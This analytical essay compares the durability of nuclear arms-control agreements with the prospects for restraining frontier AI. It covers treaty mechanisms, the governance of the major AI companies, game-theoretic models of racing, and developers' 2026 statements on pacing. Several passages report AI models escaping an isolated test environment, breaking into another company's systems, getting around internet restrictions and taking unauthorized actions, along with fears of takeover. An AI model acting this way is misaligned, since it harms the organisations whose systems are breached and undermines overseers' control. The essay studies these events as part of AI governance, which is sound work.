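| 1963 test ban | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
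| US renunciation of biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No, and not needed | Intact |
| ABM Treaty | Yes | Very little | No | Yes | Lost | Yes | Ended 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes | Until 2001 | Yes | Weakened | Lost | Ended 2019 |
| 1991 tactical withdrawals | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly intact |
| South Africa's disarmament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Intact |
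| New START | Until 2026 | Partly | Until 2020 | Yes | Weakened | Lost | Expired |

Ratification makes an agreement politically harder to leave. A president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, whereas leaving a treaty usually requires notice and a stated reason. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) found that American treaties approved by the Senate last longer than agreements that Congress approves by ordinary majorities. Presidents may choose the treaty form for commitments that already have broad support, so the form may not explain all of the difference. The ABM and INF treaties had clauses that let a president leave without a vote. According to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), governments want agreements to endure, but negotiators include such clauses because legislators are more willing to approve an agreement that their country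 can leave if its security worsens.

**Physical destruction** means that a successor who wants the weapons back has to rebuild them. It protected South Africa's disarmament well because the programme was small and the country had no reason to start again. It protected the INF Treaty less because a country with an active missile industry can design new missiles. Even dismantled warheads leave useful parts, and the United States still stores roughly 20,000 of their plutonium cores, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

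Inspection reveals cheating early and reassures governments that want to comply. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew without inspections, and the United States accused Russia over a banned cruise missile after the INF inspections had ended. This does not prove that inspectors would have prevented either violation, since they would have visited declared sites and the Soviet government hid its laboratories.

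**New bureaucracies** employ officials whose work depends on an agreement. The United States, for example, set up an agency for INF inspections. Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs about underground testing strengthened the weapons laboratories' position, which in turn made the 1963 treaty harder to undo. But bureaucracies rarely stop a president, and none saved the ABM or INF treaty.

Political support for an agreement can matter more than its legal text. The Senate approved the INF Treaty with only 5 votes against, but 26 senators opposed New START in 2010, when many Republicans had come to see arms control as a constraint on the United States more than on its rivals. A partner satisfied with the agreement mattered most where each side's restraint depended on the other's. Neither South Africa's nuclear disarmament nor the American renunciation of biological weapons needed such a partner,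 and these are the two cases in which restraint has held completely.

### What happens to commitments when leaders change

Seven cases are too few to separate these mechanisms, but larger samples of international commitments help. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) studies alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. It identifies new leaders who depended on different groups in society from their predecessors, as when a workers' party replaces a landowners' party.

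When a leader with different supporters took over a non-democracy, the government became more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end. Such a change had no effect in democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, later found broadly similar patterns in United Nations voting and economic sanctions. In trade, however, democracies also changed course after such a change in leadership.

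*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023), an interview about the book, gives two reasons for the difference. Leaders of democracies need support from a large share of the population, so the groups behind one leader overlap with those behind the next. Legislatures, courts and officials can also obstruct a leader who wants to change course. For example, Trump often attacked NATO in his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States stayed in the alliance.

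American arms control fits this account poorly. George W. Bush and Trump each withdrew from a treaty after replacing a president from the other party, and neither needed a vote in Congress. Yeltsin kept the INF Treaty even though he depended on very different supporters from Gorbachev's. Alliances may be a poor guide to arms control because they are made between friends rather than rivals. Mattes also warned that political polarisation could make democracies less steady, because fewer voters are in the middle and leaders may undo a policy only because their opponents made it.

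Changes in circumstances matter as well as changes of leader. Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007) examined alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 and found that governments were more likely to break them after international power shifted, political institutions changed or a member formed a new outside alliance. China's rise is one such shift in power, and it gave American officials a reason they had not had in 1987 to resent the INF limits.

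Governments rarely withdraw from treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, they ratified multilateral treaties more than 74,000 times and withdrew 572 times. The political scientist Averell Schmidt argues that withdrawal damages relations with the remaining members, who then ratify fewer agreements with the country that left. This may deter some later leaders from withdrawing. It deters them less when the other party has already violated the treaty, or when they don't plan to seek further agreements.

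### Whether the conversions failed to last

Neither Reagan's beliefs nor Gorbachev's passed to their successors. Bush gave up on abolition, and Putin came to see the West as a threat. Yet their treaty lasted 31 years, mostly under presidents who had had no such change of mind. They kept it because they gave up little by doing so and thought the other side was complying. When those conditions weakened, the memory of Reykjavik was not enough to preserve it. The agreements therefore lasted about as long as the conditions did, well beyond the leaders' time in office.

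Individual leaders still influenced when agreements ended. Obama accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty but stayed in it, while Trump withdrew over the same violation. Gore might have kept the ABM Treaty for years if he had become president. Three decades without a class of missiles in Europe was a real gain, so a leader's change of mind can be worthwhile even if the resulting treaty eventually ends.

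Fear of nuclear war is not enough to preserve an agreement. Trump called nuclear war the "ultimate catastrophe" in a 1990 interview and, as Kimball acknowledges, has repeatedly expressed interest in denuclearisation talks with Russia and China. Even if he is sincere, he has put a broader deal ahead of keeping the old limits, and China refuses to negotiate one because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

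## Who can decide to restrain AI, and how many of them must agree

Reagan and Gorbachev could abolish a class of missiles because their governments owned every missile the treaty covered, whereas the most capable AI systems belong to the companies that build them, known as frontier developers. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and several Chinese companies compete with them. A developer could show restraint by stopping a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model) or by holding back the release of a finished model. A chief executive can normally order either. The five American companies differ in who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so the people whose beliefs would have to change also differ.

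### Companies with controlling owners

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, controls more than 61 per cent of its votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The directors could dismiss him, but he could then replace them. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board opposed a shareholder proposal to change this voting structure, arguing that the structure lets managers focus on the long term.

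Elon Musk has similar power over xAI, which has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his special shares carry ten votes each and let him elect a majority of the board. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts his total voting power at 85.1 per cent, while a letter from investors described by Fortune (2026) puts it at 79 per cent. According to the letter, only holders of the special shares can remove Musk, so his removal would require his own vote. Nobody inside either company could easily overrule Musk or Zuckerberg if he became convinced that it should stop, or if colleagues wanted to stop and he did not.

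At Google, a model could be halted by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, or by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. But the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes and could replace the board that employs Pichai. Pichai would therefore need the founders to tolerate his decision. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if Brin were persuaded that a model should be halted, he would need Page's support to impose that decision.

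### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed beforehand, describes two special shares that carry most of the power and no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold the other through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

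Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control Anthropic as Zuckerberg controls Meta. He reportedly owns only about 2 per cent of the company (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). Most of the founders must agree on how to vote their joint share. If they cannot, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace the whole board at once (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*).

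The trust chooses four of the seven directors, so in principle it could use them to dismiss a chief executive who refused to slow down, or to protect one whom investors wanted to dismiss for slowing down. But *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that one of those four seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had not published the agreement that governs it, so outsiders could not tell how its powers might end.

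The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. It is unclear whether the board has to approve the release of a dangerous model. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit rule that it must.

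### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, although it owns only 26 per cent of the commercial company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which the state accepted the company's restructuring. The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

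Under OpenAI's internal rules, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after a staff group makes a recommendation. A committee chaired by Zico Kolter can then intervene. OpenAI could therefore hold back a model without Altman changing his mind, and it has apparently done so. Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models.

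Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony but doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require at least two foundation directors to stay off that board. Kolter was the only director who did so until September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation.

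The power to halt a release also doesn't address dangers a model poses before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The committee has a wider right to approve company actions that relate to safety and security, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could stop a training run. OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company submitted a confidential filing for a share sale in 2026. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation would keep its powers after a sale.

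### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed the board's authority to do so. A nonprofit controlled the company, the nonprofit's directors owed no duty to investors, and four of the six voted for the dismissal. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

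Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On Monday Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, said it would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who joined them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees also had a financial motive, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

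The directors legally controlled the company, but its value lay largely in employees who could leave and computers that belonged to Microsoft. Once the company was about to lose both, the directors could stand by their decision only by losing most of the company.

This was a contest over who ran OpenAI, not over whether it should slow down. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The board also explained little at the time. Staff might respond differently to a chief executive they trusted who showed them evidence of a specific danger. But a chief executive who halted development would face some of the same pressures. Researchers who disagreed could take their knowledge to a competitor, and investors could refuse more funding.

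Founders' voting shares protect against a hostile vote but not against resignations or unpaid bills. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion available, so it could survive a short pause more easily than a long one.

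One developer can also depend on another. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). PitchBook estimates that switching suppliers in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Musk could therefore disrupt Anthropic's work for a time without persuading anyone there.

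### What the US president and Xi Jinping can order

An American president commands the country's nuclear weapons but has no general power to tell a private company to stop training a model. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Presidents do have narrower powers to restrict chip exports and choose what the government buys. They can also use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production, which Joe Biden invoked in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. A president who tried to ban such runs under that law would probably face a legal challenge.

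Companies can win such challenges. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Congress could limit training by law, but a president persuaded to restrain AI would need a majority in both houses and usually sixty votes in the Senate to end debate. Informal pressure needs no votes, and companies that want government contracts and export licences have reasons to comply. States also have some power. California, for example, can by law penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety framework.

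Xi Jinping has fewer domestic obstacles. He leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, and no Chinese court or legislature is likely to overrule him. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public, so officials can block a release. They can also act against powerful owners. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision personally.

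Like the Soviet leaders Evangelista studied, Xi could act on a few experts' advice without first building a coalition. But he would still depend on officials to find and stop training runs, and some of those officials would be in cities that have invested in the companies doing the training.

### Why one conversion may change nothing

With so many decision-makers, the effect of changing one leader's mind depends on what each expects the others to do. In a simple game that illustrates this, two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are the values one developer's chief executive places on each outcome, and the other chief executive's values are the same.

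| Choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race, before conversion | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after conversion | 2 | 2 |

Before any conversion, each developer does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint.

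Suppose one chief executive comes to believe that winning the race would be dangerous, so that racing while the rival holds back is worth only 2. This executive would now prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But the rival, who has not changed their mind, will still race. Against a racing rival, restraint is worth 1 and racing is worth 2, so the first executive races too. An observer would see no change in behaviour and might wrongly conclude that the change of mind was insincere.

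If both convert, they are in an assurance game, and each will restrain if sufficiently confident that the other will. Let p be the probability that the other restrains. Restraint is then worth

3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

while racing is worth 2, so restraint is at least as good only when p is one half or more. Two sincere converts who each put the other's chance of restraint at 40 per cent would both race.

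More developers make this much harder. Suppose there are eight, five American and three Chinese, and one developer racing is enough to undo the others' restraint. If each of a developer's seven rivals restrains with probability q, independently of the others, all seven do so with probability q⁷. For that to reach one half, each rival must be about 91 per cent likely to restrain.

A state that binds its own companies reduces the number of independent deciders. If the American government binds all five of its developers, four deciders remain: the government and the three Chinese companies. The required probability then falls to about 79 per cent. If China also binds its companies, two deciders remain and the required probability falls to 50 per cent.

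A binding law also works on executives who have not changed their minds. If the expected penalty for racing is worth more than 1 in the example, racing is worth less than 3 if the rival holds back and less than 1 if the rival races. Restraint is then better in both cases. But the government would have to accept the risk that foreign developers kept racing, so it faces the same game with other countries.

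These results assume that the developers decide independently, which might not be true. A serious accident could frighten all eight at once. Each could then expect the others to restrain, even if each was far less than 91 per cent likely to do so in general. The results also depend on how the convert's values change. If the convert also comes to fear a race between equals, and values it at 1.5 instead of 2, a one-third chance that the other will restrain is enough to justify restraint. Someone who values such a race at only 1 loses nothing by restraining first, whatever the rival does. Nixon was in roughly this position with biological weapons.

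### Proving a change of mind

In the assurance game, each party needs evidence of what the other prefers. A government cannot tell whether its rival would honour mutual restraint or exploit it, and promises are little help because an exploiter would make them too. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a government can show it is trustworthy by sending a costly signal, a step large enough that an exploiter would not copy it but small enough that a trustworthy party would risk it. He argues that Gorbachev reassured Western leaders with two such signals, the unequal cuts of the INF Treaty and his 1988 announcement that he would reduce the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops.

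A signal of conversion has to harm an unconverted developer more than a converted one. In the example, an unconverted developer that deceives a converted one gains 2, because it races alone instead of against a rival. A converted developer that wins the other's trust gains only 1, because both move from racing to restraint. The unconverted developer would therefore give up more money to look trustworthy, so giving up money doesn't show that a developer has converted. Admitting permanent inspectors is a better signal because it does little harm to a developer that intends to comply but would expose one that intends to cheat. Postponing a public release while training continues in private is a poor signal because a developer that intends to race loses little by it.

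Changes of mind could also reduce danger without any agreement, according to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a less skilled team can win by taking fewer of them.

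When the teams know one another's abilities, the leading team can take precautions only up to the point where the second would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. For two teams, its level of safety is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is their enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team would be just as happy for its rival to succeed safely, and 1 if it regards the rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's system has only a 30 per cent chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance doubles to 60 per cent. A new view of the adversary, the form of conversion that Reagan's diary shows tentatively, would therefore make the race safer even if neither team stopped.

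Armstrong and colleagues also found that having more teams can increase the danger, as can giving teams more information about one another's abilities. The second finding complicates arms control, because inspectors who confirm that a rival is complying may also reveal how close it is to catching up. The model assumes that the first team to succeed gains everything and that teams cannot agree to stop, so it is a better guide to behaviour during a race than to the chances of preventing one.

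### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control involved fewer decision-makers than restraining AI would. Gorbachev could leave the British and French forces out of the INF Treaty partly because they were small compared with the two main arsenals. An AI developer a few months behind the leader would be harder to leave out of a pause, because it could take the lead while the others stopped.

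Private profit is also a stronger force in AI. Missile makers profited from the nuclear arms race and lobbied for new weapons, but their government was the main customer and could cancel an order. AI developers sell to the public and other businesses. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. He also interprets the company's filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to speed up its own development. A company that stopped would give up income that its rivals could take.

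Verifying an AI agreement would most likely mean tracking computing power instead of counting missiles, because the largest training runs need huge data centres full of specialised chips that very few factories can make. Satellites can find such buildings, but they cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their records, and companies would want to protect the trade secrets in them. Better methods also reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, so negotiators would have to keep revising any limit on computing power.

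AI also spreads more easily. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants and usually years to produce. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, which some developers publish for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models have usually been months, rather than years, behind the best closed models, whose weights are kept private.

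If only the closed developers paused, their lead would soon disappear. It might last longer if the followers slowed down too, since some of them learn from the outputs of closed models, or if the closed developers have stronger models that they have not released. But nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them, so a successor who favors restraint cannot undo an earlier release. In South Africa, it was disarmament that was hard to reverse, because de Klerk had the bombs destroyed.

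### Whether individuals matter more in AI or less

There is a good case that AI restraint depends more on individuals than nuclear arms control did. Reagan needed 67 senators to approve a treaty, whereas Zuckerberg or Musk could cancel a training run without a vote. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so leaders can defend several different choices, and Greenstein and Jervis thought that individual differences matter most in such conditions. In an assurance game, developers restrain themselves once they are confident enough that others will too. If several are almost that confident, one credible decision by a prominent rival to show restraint could convince them, so changing one leader's mind could have a very large effect.

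The opposing case rests on Greenstein's other distinction, whether the action itself changes the outcome. A chief executive may be the only person who would stop a company, but stopping it may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar model a few months later. Selection also matters, because people who believe that nobody should build such systems seldom found companies to build them, and investors seldom finance the few who do.

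Fear does not guarantee restraint among those who already lead, either. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its own filing, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own. The lone convert in the two-player example behaves the same way, but so might a company that valued only profit.

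The first case is more convincing about individual companies, and the second about the overall outcome. Controlling owners have more freedom over their companies than Reagan had over American policy, but each can halt only one developer, and one owner who keeps racing can be enough to make the others resume. An American president with a willing Congress could bind all five American companies, including those whose owners disagreed, and Xi could do the same in China. A change of mind by either leader would therefore probably matter more than one by the head of any company.

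## What AI company heads have said and done about slowing down

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate essays asking for limits on how fast the most capable AI systems advance, which their companies call pacing. Most of what chief executives have said about slowing down is either a request to governments and competitors or a promise that applies only under certain conditions. They have acted unilaterally less often, but those actions are better evidence of what they believe.

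### Early calls for a pause and Anthropic's retreat

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk may have signed it out of sincere fear of the technology, but he was starting his own AI company while asking others to pause. He had registered the company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter, and it released its first model that November.

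Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new government agency should license AI models above a certain capability level. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. Between the two hearings, ChatGPT had gained hundreds of millions of users and an administration hostile to AI regulation had taken office. He may have changed his mind about regulation or only adjusted to the new politics. By November 2026 he was again asking for proof of safeguards before each major advance, so neither earlier position lasted long enough to count as a real change of mind.

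In the safety policy it adopted in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Early in 2026, Amodei wanted governments to require transparency from developers first and add binding rules later. He was not yet asking them to impose a slower pace. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this a negligently risky bet. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, but California had taken nearly three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law.

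### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

On 4 June Anthropic's head of internal research, Marina Favaro, and its head of policy, Jack Clark, warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models. Four months earlier the company had given up its promise to pause alone. The two positions are consistent in an assurance game, where each player prefers to hold back only if the others do too.

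On 28 July employees of several frontier developers released a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would require, but they did not ask any company to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so support was not limited to junior staff.

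That month both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In mid-August Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had found that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

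The August pause kept Astra off the market only briefly. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the model was in such heavy use that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work as well. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* lists outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, the company's own tests for a short time, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward it for success. Most of this training had resumed before the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers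 to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return. In mid-August Anthropic's conduct was apparently more cautious than its public position.

These pauses were for repairs after a failure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

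### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

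He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compared studying those models to investigating human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He now thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

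The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

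Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and the company has since begun working with such evaluators, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The other two were requests. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that some useful forms of coordination would need government support because they were "legally challenging". American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, so the companies cannot simply negotiate a joint pause as two governments could.

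Other company heads joined the call within two days, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Musk and Altman said that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis called the essay a step in the right direction, according to 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, published in The Beijing News. Musk gave up nothing by endorsing the call, and a similar gesture he made in 2023 had changed little. Altman had not needed persuading, since OpenAI was already calling for a slower race on 9 September, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He had also told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals.

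Altman's actions over the rest of September are more informative than his endorsement. He postponed OpenAI's share sale beyond the end of the year, saying much safety work remained. On 26 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and testing of its newest models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access.

### A shared limit on capability

In November Pachocki published figures on how well OpenAI's models had predicted text since GPT-3.5, and proposed that developers use this measure to set common limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the proposal on 23 November. The measure comes from pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Let p be the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came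 next. The loss L is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, and perplexity is

perplexity = e^L

If a model gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would commit not to let its models go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor them well enough.

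Pachocki wrote that the published figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

A week later Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that disobeyed. The INF Treaty had settled at least the first two of these points.

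Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but he did not think the measure could serve as a limit by itself. It is easy to manipulate, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep going by doing more reinforcement learning. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons had a similar flaw. It restricted missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile.

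### The delay announced on 30 November

Amodei's second essay went further than the first because it reported that Anthropic had already put off pre-training its next generation of models from November to January. The table sorts the two companies' main positions at the beginning of December.

| Company | Acts it has taken alone | Requests to others | Promises with a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
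| Anthropic | Delayed pre-training by at least six weeks; held back general releases until its filters against misuse improve; waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A federal law requiring risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and pacing | To extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory; to stop if it concludes that nobody can build AI safely |
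| OpenAI | Paused training and testing in September; published its loss figures | Shared limits on capability and common safety standards | Never to build superintelligence if that means surrendering human control |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His promise to stop therefore depends on a conclusion he says he has not reached, and only Anthropic would judge whether it had reached that conclusion. OpenAI's promise has the same weakness.

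Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to improve its successors, but Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the period may grow longer. In recent months, the company has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are following, including several of its most senior capability researchers. Because experienced researchers are scarce, these transfers may be a better sign of changed priorities than the delay.

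A successor could quickly undo any of these acts because no law requires them. Anthropic abandoned its 2023 pause commitment after less than three years.

### Whether development slowed

On 5 November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

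METR's estimate supports one of the two reasons Amodei gave in September for changing his mind. It also shows that his company had not slowed down by October, but it does not cover the delay that began in November.

The six-week delay itself will probably have little effect. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to assess both of Amodei's measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic also waits 14 days with every new model, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a 60 to 90 day wait, those delays would be about two months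 and three and a half to five months. Lifland attaches wide uncertainty to these figures and thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low, but the delay would still be short if it were several times longer.

The delay may not have changed Anthropic's plans either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pre-training one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they could see the earlier training schedule and publish their findings.

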